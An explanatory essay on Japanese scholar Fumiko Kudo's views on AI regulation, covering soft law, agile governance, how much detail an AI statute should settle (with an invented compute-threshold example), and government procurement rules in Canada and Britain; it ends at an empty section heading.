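# Fumiko Kudo on soft law and agile governance for AI in Japan

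## Soft law, agile governance and Kudo's place in Japanese AI policy

Fumiko Kudo (工藤郁子) is a Japanese scholar of information law who works on the governance of data and artificial intelligence. She sat on the Cabinet Office panel whose recommendations laid the groundwork for Japan's AI Act of 2025. Before that Act, the Japanese government dealt with AI mostly through voluntary guidelines, alongside general statutes such as the Penal Code and the personal information law. It also had an accompanying theory of rule-making called "agile governance", based on the idea that governments, firms and citizens should keep evaluating and revising their rules instead of fixing them once. This is the setting for Kudo's writing on guidelines, standards, procurement and consultation, and for her interest in what a statute has to settle.

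### Career and books

Kudo is a specially appointed associate professor at the University of Osaka's Research Centre on Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues. She previously worked at the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan, according to *Fumiko Kudo*, her profile on the OECD's AI policy site. The Forum set up the centre in 2018 with the Asia Pacific Initiative and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which developed agile governance. METI (2022) noted in *Agile Governance Update* that the centre's fields of work included agile governance. Kudo may not have helped to write the doctrine, since she was not on METI's January 2022 list of members of its study group on the subject.

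Kudo's advisory work extends beyond Japan. Her July 2026 slide deck, *AI for Scienceの政策動向* (工藤, 2026), lists both the Cabinet Office's Panel on AI Systems and the fourth working group for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can use that code to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, so Kudo has worked on preparing a statute as well as on a code that supports compliance with one.

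The same slides list three Japanese books she contributed to. For one of them, "AI and the Constitution" (『AIと憲法』, 2018), Kudo wrote the chapter on AI and elections. The administrative lawyer Akemi Yokota summarised the chapter in a review, Yokota (横田, 2019), *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学*. Kudo starts from a scenario, modelled on the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which political camps use fakes against each other. She doubts that free competition between ideas will weed out the false ones. Fake news is partly an entertainment business (some pro-Trump stories in 2016 came from Macedonia), and AI could produce it faster than fact-checkers can check it.

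Kudo describes pressure on platforms to act as gatekeepers, either under legislation or through self-regulation, and the experiments they had already run, such as ranking fake stories lower or prompting people to vote. Some see these experiments as benign "nudges", and others as "digital gerrymandering", a manipulation of the information environment comparable to rigging constituency boundaries. Kudo observes that the Japanese Constitution does little to settle the dispute, because its regulatory density (規律密度) on elections is low. The preamble requires elections to be proper but does not define a desirable election, so it cannot determine the limits of the electoral methods in Article 43.

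Kudo then presents one possible safeguard, "meta self-determination", which means that people should be able to choose among the digital environments that shape their choices. She also lists the obstacles. Somebody would have to provide the choice, correct abuses and perhaps compel compliance, and it is unclear who would do this or how. In Yokota's account, Kudo does not choose between legislation and self-regulation. But the chapter shows her early interest in how much a legal text decides and how much it leaves open, a question she returns to in her August 2024 opinion on AI legislation.

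Her chapter in "Robots, AI and the Law" (『ロボット・AIと法』, 2018) compares Europe with the United States. The book's opening chapter, in Shishido, Kudo and colleagues (宍戸, 工藤, 2018), summarizes the contrast: European public bodies approached robots as an extension of manufacturing, while the American information industry led a debate about self-regulating AI. For Europe, Kudo covers guidelines on regulating robotics and proposed civil-law rules. Neither the summary nor the headings of her chapter show which approach she preferred. Kudo's slides give only the title of the third book, "Dignity and AI/Robots" (『尊厳とAI・ロボット』), which is not enough to attribute an argument to her.

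### Soft law, hard law and co-regulation

Soft law consists of principles, guidelines, standards and codes that shape conduct but are not legally enforceable in themselves. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries issued in April 2024, are soft law, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them.

Hard law consists of binding rules in statutes and the orders made under them. In *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), the government's AI Strategy Team (AI戦略チーム) cited the Road Transport Vehicle Act as an example that already applies to AI. The Act bars anyone from putting a car on the road unless the state has confirmed that it meets the safety standards. Officials must also examine a self-driving system under the conditions for which its maker designed it.

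Co-regulation lies between the two. The state sets aims and oversees, while firms work out and apply the detailed rules. METI's example is the certification scheme of Japan's Sharing Economy Association. The government issued guidelines, and the association, made up of sharing businesses, based its own rules on them. Third parties assess the safety and credibility of each service before the association certifies it.

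Real systems mix hard and soft law. The Strategy Team read the EU's AI Act as broad hard law that would rely on technical standards and guidelines in practice. Calling a country's approach "soft" or "hard" therefore leaves out much, especially who writes the details and what happens to a firm that ignores them.

### What METI meant by agile governance

METI's study group published three "Governance Innovation" reports, which METI's summary slides, *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022), date to July 2020, July 2021 and August 2022. The first argued that a new model was needed, the second proposed agile governance by name, and the third described the process and the incentives for taking part. "Governance" here means the design and operation of technical, organisational and social systems that keep risks acceptable while getting the most out of innovation.

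The reports start from "Society 5.0", the government's name for a society that tightly joins digital systems to the physical world. Traditional regulation sorts business by industry, imposes detailed and uniform duties, supervises compliance and punishes breaches. METI argued that this approach fails once services cut across industries and change quickly. Specific duties go out of date, and officials struggle to choose one method of monitoring for very different systems. When connected systems or an autonomous decision cause an accident, it is hard to find the responsible party. Services cross borders, and ministries organised by sector cannot oversee a product that combines transport, payment and personal data. These problems share an underlying cause, which is that companies know far more about their technology than the regulator does.

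METI did not think markets or citizens could simply take over. Customers often cannot judge how a firm handles their data, and a dominant firm can leave them no real choice. Citizens can vote and answer public consultations, but METI conceded that their comments and requests for documents had not influenced administration enough.

Its alternative is a cycle, which any actor can run, public or private:

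1. Analyse the conditions and risks, then set goals, balancing them where they conflict.
2. Design a system to reach the goals. "System" includes technologies, rules and organisations.
3. Put the system into operation, while disclosing its goals, design and performance to outsiders.
4. Evaluate whether the system has met the goals, and improve the design if it has not.

Steps two to four form an inner loop, much like the plan-do-check-act routine that companies use in quality management. METI added an outer loop, in which those in charge must keep re-examining the surrounding conditions, including changes in the law, even when a system is meeting its goals, and revise those goals where necessary. In a May 2021 analysis, Hiroshi Nakagawa (中川), a member of the study group, singled out this feature because it means agile governance can change the goals behind the rules as well as the way people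 apply them.

That sounds alarming if the goals include privacy or human rights. METI answered with a hierarchy in which constitutional values develop slowly, through wide deliberation, and the fast cycle operates at a lower level, where people translate those values into rules for, for example, a delivery-drone service. METI also expected values formed in particular fields to alter the higher-order ones more often than they do now. It did not say who decides when a local revision is large enough to need the whole public's consent.

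The model also gives businesses the central role, turning them from "rule-taker to rule-maker". They help to write rules, monitor their own compliance and account for it publicly. The state gives up its monopoly on writing and enforcing rules and becomes a facilitator that brings the parties together, creates incentives and builds shared infrastructure such as digital identity. Citizens and communities contribute their values and assess what firms and officials do. METI developed this last role the least, with pages on incentives for companies but about half a page on why ordinary people would take part. Its answer was that their suggestions should lead to real changes.

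One respondent to the public consultation on *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.3* (2022) objected that METI was putting innovation first. METI denied this in its replies and said the final goals were people's happiness and freedom.

### Agile does not mean soft

The rules in the cycle can be binding. In METI's outline, regulation sets the level of the goals, businesses choose the methods, and market participants and citizens keep assessing the results. METI accepted that regulations might also prescribe the details where an accident would be extremely dangerous, as in a nuclear power plant.

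Its showcase was the Digital Platform Transparency Act, a statute in force since 2021. The Act requires operators of specified platforms to disclose trading terms, set up their own procedures and send the government a self-assessment. The economy minister reviews the self-assessment after hearing from business partners, consumers and academics, and publishes the result, which operators are expected to use to improve. The duty to report is hard law, but each company largely decides the content of its procedures. METI also expected the reviews to inform changes to government ordinances and guidelines.

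METI's proposals on liability went further. It argued that under present law a firm's safest course is to comply formally and do nothing extra, so it suggested strict criminal liability for accidents involving highly uncertain products. A firm that had caused a foreseeable kind of harm would supply information and pay compensation. If the harm was unforeseeable, prosecutors would hold off as long as the firm cooperated with the investigation and promised improvements. A firm that refused would face prosecution, substantial fines and the loss of its certification, so the scheme would not amount to deregulation.

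Chizuru Suga, who had just moved from heading the World Economic Forum's Japan centre to METI, told the study group in September 2021 that agile governance could mass-produce guidelines that nobody can enforce. The minutes of that meeting, METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第14回 議事録* (2021), also record a call for hard law that would give companies a reason to practise agile governance and a means of verifying that they do. One participant feared an "agile governance wash", by analogy with greenwashing. Another reported that some businesspeople had misread the second report as allowing only hard law or only soft law. A statute to promote governance reform was also suggested, and Suga replied that METI was willing to pursue legislation if the discussion led there.

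The minutes also show that there was little practical experience to draw on. A participant proposed collecting success stories and, if there were none, creating some. METI's reports give many examples of single elements of the cycle but do not test whether the full cycle produces better rules than ordinary legislation with periodic review.

### The narrower principle of 2021

"Agile governance" has a second official meaning, and Kudo's August 2024 opinion refers to a principle of that name. In November 2021 the government created the Digital Extraordinary Administrative Advisory Committee, chaired by the prime minister, to drive digital and regulatory reform. Agile governance is the second of the five digital principles the committee drew up. Under this principle, regulators should specify which risk to reduce or what performance to achieve instead of imposing rigid, uniform procedures. They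 should also use data in supervision and keep rules open to continuous updating. The Cabinet approved a plan containing the five principles on 24 December 2021.

METI explained in a footnote that the committee's principle is agile governance in a narrow sense, confined to regulation, whereas METI's own concept also covers companies, communities and technical design. The narrow version is an instruction to the state about how to regulate, and it presupposes regulation. Someone can invoke it when arguing about how to draft a statute without endorsing METI's wider plan to make businesses the leading rule-makers.

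### Where things stood in mid-2024

Japan started with soft law for AI. In 2021, METI published guidelines on putting AI principles into practice, which it presented as a tool of agile governance. A unified set, the AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.0, followed in April 2024. It states ten common themes, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and adds separate points for developers, providers and users of AI. Companies working on advanced systems get further guidance from the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that Japan led in 2023. The government called the guidelines a "Living Document" and planned to revise them with outside participation.

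Officials had already been studying how to secure compliance with such codes since November 2023, after critics argued that voluntary discipline might not reduce risks sufficiently and that healthy competition might itself need regulation. This study led to the AI Strategy Team's paper of May 2024. The paper linked agile governance closely to soft law, on the grounds that AI moves too fast for hard law to discipline companies properly and that business and academic experts had recommended constant revision instead. This use of the idea is narrower than METI's reports support, since they had included statutes and sanctions in the model.

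The Strategy Team also considered hard law. It noted that Japan had no hard law aimed specifically at large or high-risk AI, while the EU was about to impose duties on such systems and the United States at the time required reports from developers of the largest models. The team thought guidelines were appropriate for low-risk developers and regulation was best avoided. In fields such as medical devices and self-driving cars, it looked to existing sectoral statutes. For developers of powerful general-purpose models, it suggested considering co-regulation, in which a statute would set basic duties on risk management and information, and a specialist body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute would work out the details with industry.

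The paper also set out the objections. Regulation could reassure users and so encourage adoption, but it would cost firms money and might deter them from useful projects. Japan would find it hard to enforce rules against a foreign developer who ignored them. The team also worried about regulatory capture, because officials who cannot see inside a system may come to depend on the companies they supervise. It proposed gathering experts in a public-private body, which would help only if those experts were independent enough to disagree with the companies.

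The team left the choice open. The AI Strategy Council's (ＡＩ戦略会議) *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), a draft decision of July 2024, proposed a Panel on AI Systems to examine what form Japan's AI regime should take in light of the May paper, including whether the guidelines needed legislation behind them. The AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo was to chair it, with the head of the AI Safety Institute as deputy. The fourteen members included Kudo and other legal scholars, practising lawyers, people from NEC, Fujitsu and NTT, and one representative of a consumer advisers' association. Meetings were to be closed in principle, though the chair would normally publish minutes or some other account. The panel first met in August 2024, the same month Kudo put her own view of AI legislation in writing.

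## How much an AI statute should settle

Kudo submitted a one-page opinion on AI legislation, *第1回 AI制度研究会・第11回 AI戦略会議（合同開催）における意見* (工藤, 2024), for the first session of the Panel on AI Systems, held jointly with the AI Strategy Council on 2 August 2024. She asks the panel to consider whether existing law secures basic principles, how Japanese rules will work alongside foreign ones, and whether any new rules could still work as technology and markets change. She does not say whether Japan needs an AI statute or whether guidelines are enough. Her advice on drafting applies only if the panel concludes that large language models or general-purpose models need new rules.

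The Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes of the joint meeting, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), do not name the panel members who spoke, but one remark is very probably Kudo's because it has the same three parts as her signed page, in the same order. The remark also includes a provision for reviewing the law every few years, which her page does not mention.

### Principles before risk levels

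Kudo begins with the kind of society AI rules should serve. She rejects one in which AI and companies dominate people and the state, and one in which the state uses AI and companies to dominate people. She wants individuals to be able to use AI to obtain what they value and to act on it. Then she asks whether present law properly secures the rule of law, fundamental human rights, due process and fairness, principles the Hiroshima AI Process had also confirmed.

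She thinks that in many areas it does, and she credits ministries with steady progress on new problems in their own fields. She worries about problems that no ministry is handling. She wants the panel to survey the whole government's work, make clear how far each part has got, and look for urgent high-risk areas and for issues that the ministries' separate reviews have missed.

Hiring software shows what such a gap might look like, though the example comes from another panel member, the law professor Susumu Hirano. In a memorandum of December 2024 (平野), Hirano called for checks on whether employers who use AI in recruitment comply with the ban on indirect discrimination in the Equal Employment Opportunity Act. Those checks would enforce a law Japan already has. But an unnamed member had argued in August that inaccurate or opaque assessments of people cause problems that the personal information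 law does not cover. Even if labour officials checked for discrimination and privacy officials for misuse of data, a rejected applicant might still have no way of learning that the score was inaccurate.

Some companies doubted that existing law had gaps. In the hearing of 10 September 2024, recorded in 内閣府's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), Fujimura of the AI developer Preferred Networks knew of no concrete case that existing law could not handle. Furukawa, a lawyer at the AI company ABEJA, thought that because nobody had spelled out how existing statutes applied to AI, people wrongly believed Japan had no AI regulation. Furukawa saw value in official guidance explaining how they applied. Kudo's survey would test both claims, and the result could well count against new legislation.

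Kudo also describes the risk-based approach, which matches the strictness of a rule to the size of the risk, as only a method. Ogawa (小川, 2024) interviewed Japanese firms and surveyed citizens for *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, and found that both groups widely accepted the approach. But people can agree that greater risks need stricter rules and still disagree about what counts as a risk. A hiring system that is accurate on average but never explains a rejection looks fairly safe to someone who cares about accuracy, but dangerous to someone who cares about due process. Kudo therefore asks for more discussion of what the rules are for.

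### Bridges between national rules

By August 2024 several governments were passing AI laws, writing technical standards to match them and staffing supervisory bodies. Kudo warned that the results might be incompatible and could obstruct people who develop or use AI across borders. She thought it natural for rules to differ because economies, societies and cultures differ, and said Japan should build "bridges" between the different rules. She presented this as continuing work that began with the G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in 2016.

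The page does not describe a bridge in detail, but there is one in the papers for the same meeting, where Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that it had worked on a "crosswalk" between the AI Guidelines for Business and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. A crosswalk matches the items in one document with those in another, so that a firm that has done the work for one can see what remains for the other. This works well for voluntary frameworks, but it helps less when only one country makes a duty binding, because the firm must then meet the stricter rule whatever the crosswalk shows.

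A stronger link between countries' rules would let a test done in one country count in another. In November 2026, Anthropic Japan proposed to a Cabinet Office working group that one model evaluation and one report should be valid in several countries, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る*. Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group had already told the panel in 2024 that different rules in each region made compliance a heavy burden.

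Such an arrangement would require Japan to trust evaluations it did not carry out. If international standards were the common test, the people who wrote them would have decided part of Japanese law. In September 2024, one panel member objected to leaving equality and human dignity solely to existing standards processes.

### The argument about statutory detail

Kudo's third point is the most compressed of the three. Step by step, it runs as follows:

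1. If Japan needs new rules for large language models or general-purpose models, a statute must define what it covers.
2. A definition that follows today's technology too closely will stop fitting as the technology changes. The statute will remain in force but become hollow, with little left to govern.
3. Cabinet orders, ministerial orders and technical standards may therefore carry the detail, since officials and standards bodies can revise them without a new statute.
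4. But these delegated rules could drift away from the statute's purpose, from basic principles and from democratic control of the administration.
5. The statute must therefore keep a fairly high regulatory density, meaning that it settles a good deal itself and steers the rules made under it.
6. To keep the rules current, the state should institutionalise an exchange in which the private side supplies its latest knowledge and officials respond with improvements. Kudo points to the government's agile governance principle as a model.

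The claim that detailed rules become outdated is strongest for technical definitions and numbers. A duty to report serious accidents can stay the same while the models change completely. How outdated a statute becomes also depends heavily on how quickly the Diet can act. The Diet passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, according to a Cabinet Office summary, just under ten months after the panel's first session. Amending a number every year would keep a statute from becoming entirely outdated, but the Diet would have to find the time, and AI changes a lot in a year. Regular reviews can force the Diet to consider changes. Another member cited the personal information law, which is reviewed every three years, and mentioned statutes that expire on a fixed date.

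Delegated rules can be slow too. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, came out in December 2023. Takamura, from the Japanese committee that works on such standards, told the panel in September 2024 that the Japanese version was still being drafted. Takamura also described how the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that fit its laws. Japan had no comparable link between AI rules and standards, so if a Japanese statute left its details to standards, someone would first have to commission them.

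International standards threaten democratic control more than ministerial orders do. Ministers answer to the Diet, but the committees that write international standards do not, and companies send their own staff to these committees. Kudo's condition therefore matters more for standards than for orders, although she applies it to delegated rules generally.

Kudo does not say how high "fairly high" is. Each added provision gives the statute more control over officials, but it may also go out of date. A statute can control officials and stay current if it is detailed about things that change slowly (its purpose, who owes duties, the rights of the people affected, the limits on officials) and sets few technical values. Kudo does not draw this line in those words, but it is a natural reading of her demand that the statute's purpose should guide the orders. A purpose clause alone would constrain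 officials little, because a minister could defend almost any order under a statute that promised both innovation and safety.

In *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*, Ochiai and colleagues (落合, 2026), writing as members of the government's regulatory reform council, recommended performance-based rules like those in the agile governance principle. Such rules should last longer than detailed designs, but somebody still has to decide how to measure performance.

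Companies have reasons to withhold from officials some of what they know about their models. Fujimura thought it unrealistic to expect foreign companies to give Japan information that bears on national security, even if a statute required it. In the hearing of 12 September, recorded in 内閣府's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), Google's Eunice Huang supported disclosure in principle but wanted to balance it against privacy and intellectual property. An effective exchange of information between officials and companies would probably need to protect trade secrets and penalise misleading answers. Kudo's page covers neither. METI later addressed incentives in *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025), which proposes reforming regulation, sanctions and liability together.

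### One number, drafted three ways

Kudo offers no worked example, but an invented one can help test her argument. Suppose Japan had passed a statute that covered only AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion calculations. This figure is realistic, since California uses it to define frontier models, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk from 10^25 operations, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

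Kojima of Microsoft Japan also supported a threshold of this kind in the 2024 hearings. Kojima recommended basing it on computation, partly to match American and European practice and partly because the companies that supply computing infrastructure can see when a developer crosses the threshold. Kojima conceded that the trend towards smaller models might eventually make computation a poorer measure.

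That has happened quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more out of the same computation, had dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

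If the statute had fixed the threshold, every developer would have known whether its models were covered, and the Diet would have voted on the number. But the statute would have missed most of a leading developer's new models, and officials could not have fixed this until the Diet passed an amendment. The statute would have been only partly hollow in Kudo's sense, since it might still have covered the largest models. Starting at 10^25 would have delayed the problem but covered some less capable models in the meantime.

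Suppose the statute covers "models designated by ministerial order" and adds no further criteria. The minister could lower the figure fairly quickly, or replace it with a test of what a model can do. The minister could also raise it to spare a favoured company, or lower it so far that the order covered university projects. Critics would struggle to show that either order departed from the statute, because the statute would contain no purpose or limit to judge the order by.

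Kudo's position suggests a third draft. The statute could state a purpose, such as preventing general-purpose models from giving serious help to people planning mass-casualty attacks, and require the minister to choose a threshold that serves it. It could also allow the minister to use both computation and measured capability, exempt models that pose no such danger, and require the minister to publish reasons and report annually to the Diet. The minister could then have responded to evidence like Kaplan's without waiting for an amendment, and a developer or citizen could have argued that the new threshold did not serve the statute's purpose.

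The third draft seems the best of them, but it has drawbacks. A borderline developer would have less certainty than under a fixed number, and capability is harder to measure than computation. Furukawa told the panel that developers had no agreed method or dataset for safety testing, so nobody could usefully compare their results. A statute might still use computation as a first filter that triggers a closer test.

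Japanese officials now face the same choice. According to 日本時事新聞, a member of the Cabinet Office working group argued in October 2026 that the computation involved would fall, so the rules should also include a measure of capability. The group's November outline would limit new duties to providers of AI that could play a central part in causing serious harm. The outline does not yet specify how to decide which AI meets that description.

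### Speed and open consultation

Kudo wants rules that officials can improve quickly and continually. She also writes that collecting the views of many stakeholders through open, transparent procedures, and reconciling them, takes time and effort and is worth both. The two remarks don't contradict each other, because the first is about rules under a possible statute and the second is about ministries' reviews of their own fields. Still, anyone running the process would feel the tension between speed and consultation. Lowering the compute threshold, for example, is a technical update that also decides which companies carry legal duties and which risks everyone else has to accept. METI's idea of changing detailed rules quickly and values slowly doesn't help much here, because the threshold is a detailed rule that also reflects a judgment about values.

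Moving a rule from a guideline into an order may delay it by only a few weeks and give outsiders a firmer right to comment. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires ministries to take public comments for at least 30 days before they issue an order, and to publish how they dealt with them. The AI Act, by comparison, took ten months. Voluntary consultations can be much shorter than 30 days. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (新経済連盟, 2026) that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on its draft AI Basic Plan, and asked for about a month. The federation had made a similar complaint about the consultation on a set of AI guidelines.

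Kudo wants officials to reconcile views as well as collect them, so a month of written comments would not be enough. It also matters who takes part. Eight of the ten witnesses at the hearings of 10 and 12 September 2024 came from companies. A consumer advisers' representative sat on the panel, and after the first hearing one member said the panel should go on to consider the general public's perspective. Kudo's term for the people who would supply knowledge, "the private side", is broad enough to include users and researchers, but she does not say how they would be heard. If the permanent exchange drew on the same mix of witnesses, officials would learn a lot about cost and feasibility but little from people affected by AI, such as job applicants rejected by hiring software.

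A statute could let the minister issue an order in an emergency and consult afterwards. The order would expire unless the minister renewed it after a full consultation. Kudo does not propose this, but it would fit both of her demands.

### The case for existing law and guidelines

The companies that preferred existing law and guidelines had a serious argument. Furukawa held that nobody can assess an AI system's risk apart from its use, and that sector laws already apply at the point of use. A rule aimed at all large models would burden harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Nemoto of the telecoms company NTT proposed starting with soft law, collecting cases of actual harm, and then passing hard law against those harms. Such a statute would prohibit only known harms, so legislators would not have to guess what else might cause harm.

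Fujimura added that disclosure and reporting duties are a heavy burden on start-ups, and doubted that foreign companies would meet their legal responsibilities in Japan, so domestic firms might be the only ones to comply. In Fujimura's view, starting with strict rules and relaxing them later would not help, because a country that fell behind in AI could not catch up. Fujimura also expected market pressure to prevent some unethical conduct, because Japanese companies worry about their reputations and customers avoid unethical products, and thought the state should legislate only where that pressure fails.

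The business federation Keidanren found similar views when it surveyed members between 30 August and 11 September 2024. Naganuma (永沼, 2024) presented the replies to the panel in *AI制度に関する基本的考え方*. Respondents treated existing law and the guidelines as a baseline, wanted hard law limited to risks that current law cannot cover, and called for hard law to be debated industry by industry. Naganuma noted that this was not necessarily Keidanren's formal position. The slides do not give the number of respondents, and nearly all of the replies came from developers, providers and users of AI, so they are evidence of little beyond business opinion.

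The Keidanren replies come close to Kudo's position on drafting. They call for the government to set overall goals and for AI companies and engineers to have a say in designing the system. But they would leave the detail to industry, whereas Kudo considers setting it through orders and standards that follow the statute's direction, with officials accountable for the result.

Other panel members doubted that guidelines reach the firms that most need them. Matsuo, the chair, opened both September hearings by recalling a point made in August that some people do not follow guidelines. One member had described explaining the AI Guidelines for Business to foreign companies, which turned to another topic once they heard there was no penalty. The same member said that major companies comply anyway. This member wanted certification or subsidies so that conscientious firms would not lose out, and legal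 power to make companies disclose information. This is one person's experience, and the August minutes contain no count of firms that ignored the guidelines.

Still, it exposes a weakness in NTT's plan. Lawmakers have to learn about harms before they can legislate against them, and careless companies have the least reason to disclose them. At the hearing where Nemoto spoke, one member called collecting cases the hardest part. According to the working group's 2026 outline, as reported by 日本時事新聞, some businesses did not cooperate with government inquiries under the AI Act. The outline does not identify the businesses or the inquiries, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

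In August 2024 one unnamed member had suggested co-regulation as a middle course. Model developers would report regularly on their risk management, and report serious incidents when they occur, while existing law, standards and guidelines would govern providers and users. These reports would supply some of the facts that NTT's plan lacks, with little burden on most firms. Even a statute this small would have to identify which developers must report and define a serious incident. By Kudo's argument, the Diet should settle the purpose and limits of those terms before a ministry sets the figures.

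## Government purchasing as a source of AI rules

Companies that lose interest in a guideline because it carries no penalty may still do what a customer asks. Kudo discussed the government as such a customer in *「政府によるAIの適正な調達と利用」に関する政策動向* (工藤, 2024), a set of slides for the Panel on AI Systems dated 26 December 2024. That August, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had made the government's purchase and use of AI one of four principles for the panel's work, reasoning that government practice has large effects elsewhere. The slides outline how government purchasing could influence the market, survey foreign rules and list what Japan still needed.

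### How a tender can act as a rule

Public purchasing by ministries, local governments and public-interest bodies makes up about 10 to 15% of GDP in OECD countries. Governments already use it to pursue other aims, such as environmental protection, gender equality and support for small firms. Kudo notes a hope that the government's requests for proposals and assessment schemes will also serve as benchmarks and soft law for AI.

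Kudo's example is ISMAP, the Japanese government's security assessment scheme for cloud services. A ministry that buys a cloud service to handle confidential information must in principle choose one from the ISMAP list. A provider that stays off the list can still sell to private customers, but it gives up most of that government business. A provider that joins may find it cheaper to run one secure service for all its customers than to keep a laxer version for private ones. Private customers can also consult the list instead of assessing each provider themselves.

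In the 2024 Keidanren survey, some companies asked for AI purchasing criteria that businesses could consult, as they can with ISMAP. But Kudo's slides include no measured case of purchasing rules changing the wider market. The GDP figure covers everything governments buy, including roads and hospital equipment, so it is a poor guide to their weight in the AI market. A ministry probably has more influence over a Japanese company building it a chatbot than over the foreign developer of the underlying model.

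### What a public buyer has to worry about

Kudo divides the risks into those before and after generative AI. The earlier debate centred on systems that analyse data about people, for example to recognise faces in public places, screen immigration applications or allocate nursery places. Such systems could invade privacy, discriminate, or produce decisions that nobody could explain or answer for. Generative AI brought chatbots, automatic translation and code-writing, which can spread false medical information or leak confidential data. One cause of leaks is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions that override its intended ones.

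The older risks remain, and a chatbot that advises officials on benefit claims could combine them with the newer ones. Kudo adds the risk of adopting AI too late, recalling Japan's "digital defeat" in the pandemic, and the risk of depending on foreign services that an international conflict could cut off. She also mentions corrupt ties between governments and particular companies. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Safety checks can delay adoption, and a preference for domestic suppliers can protect a favoured firm.

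The World Economic Forum, where Kudo used to work, published guidelines on buying AI in June 2020, with a workbook for officials and a report on a pilot with the British government. It also held workshops with governments including Japan's. Canada and Britain went further and created instruments that their own officials must use.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

In 2018 Canada began testing an AI system to speed up the processing of immigration applications. Researchers at the University of Toronto warned of discrimination and invasion of privacy, and in 2019 the government brought in a Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive requires an algorithmic impact assessment, which works as follows, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*:

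1. At the start of the design phase, the department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 75.
2. The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off that score.
3. The result, as a percentage, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.
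4. The directive sets safeguards for each level. Higher levels bring stricter requirements on peer review and human involvement. At every level, the department must take legal advice, test and monitor the system, and give people a way to challenge its decisions.
5. The department repeats the assessment before the system goes into use and publishes the final result in English and French. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

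A system that scores 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If the department also earned 60 mitigation points, it would qualify for the deduction, and the score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The department could reach 60 without any points for consultation, because the other mitigation questions are worth 65 points. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing about a risk can make a system look safer. Publication at least lets outsiders notice this and object.

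The assessment is still mandatory. Canada updated the tool in 2025 and planned to withdraw the old version at the end of the year, and the Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to the directive. The rules cover systems that departments buy as well as those they build, so departments must consider whether a supplier's licence terms or trade secrets would stop them from testing its product. This is much easier to settle before they sign the contract.

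### Britain's two-tier public record

Britain published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. A public body fills in a two-tier template, and the government posts the completed record online. The first tier is for the general public and covers the tool's name, why and how the body uses it, and where to find out more. The second is for specialists and covers technical details, namely who is responsible, what data the tool uses, how it affects decisions, and what the body has done about the risks. The template has no score and triggers no safeguards, so its effect depends on people reading the records and asking questions.

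In her slides, Kudo describes the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) as voluntary. This was already out of date for central government, which had announced a mandatory requirement in February 2024. The UK government published its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) nine days before the date on her slides. According to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or interact directly with the public.

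Ministers backed the mandate, but departments did not file records automatically. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to file, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would submit their records straight away, so her team drew up a plan to work with departments. By spring 2026 the government had published 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments had met a target of recording every tool identified by March 2025, though the target did not cover their associated public bodies. The Government Digital Service examined whether the records increase public trust in March 2026, according to its page *Working in the open*.

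### What Kudo asked for

Kudo credited Japan with acting fairly early on security. In May 2023, for example, ministries agreed on rules for using ChatGPT and similar services at work. She thought Japan now needed rules, built around concrete cases, for responsible use, as well as rules for responding to incidents.

Kudo also wanted Japan to have an overall design for public purchasing that promotes innovation, in AI and other fields, and a comprehensive system to secure reporting, audit and control. Japan's Accounting Act regulates how the state buys things, but Japan had only guidelines on using purchasing to promote innovation. Public bodies in Europe can pay for research up to a prototype, place a large first order for a nearly finished product, or combine the two. Kudo does not say that the system must rest on a statute, but she contrasts Japan's guidelines with foreign arrangements that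 run from laws and regulations down to operating schemes, which suggests that she thought guidelines alone were not enough.

At a joint meeting on the same day, the digital minister and the economy ministry promised a guideline on AI purchasing by the following spring, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The guideline was already planned, so Kudo's slides did not prompt it, though they may have informed it.

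### What Japanese ministries must now do

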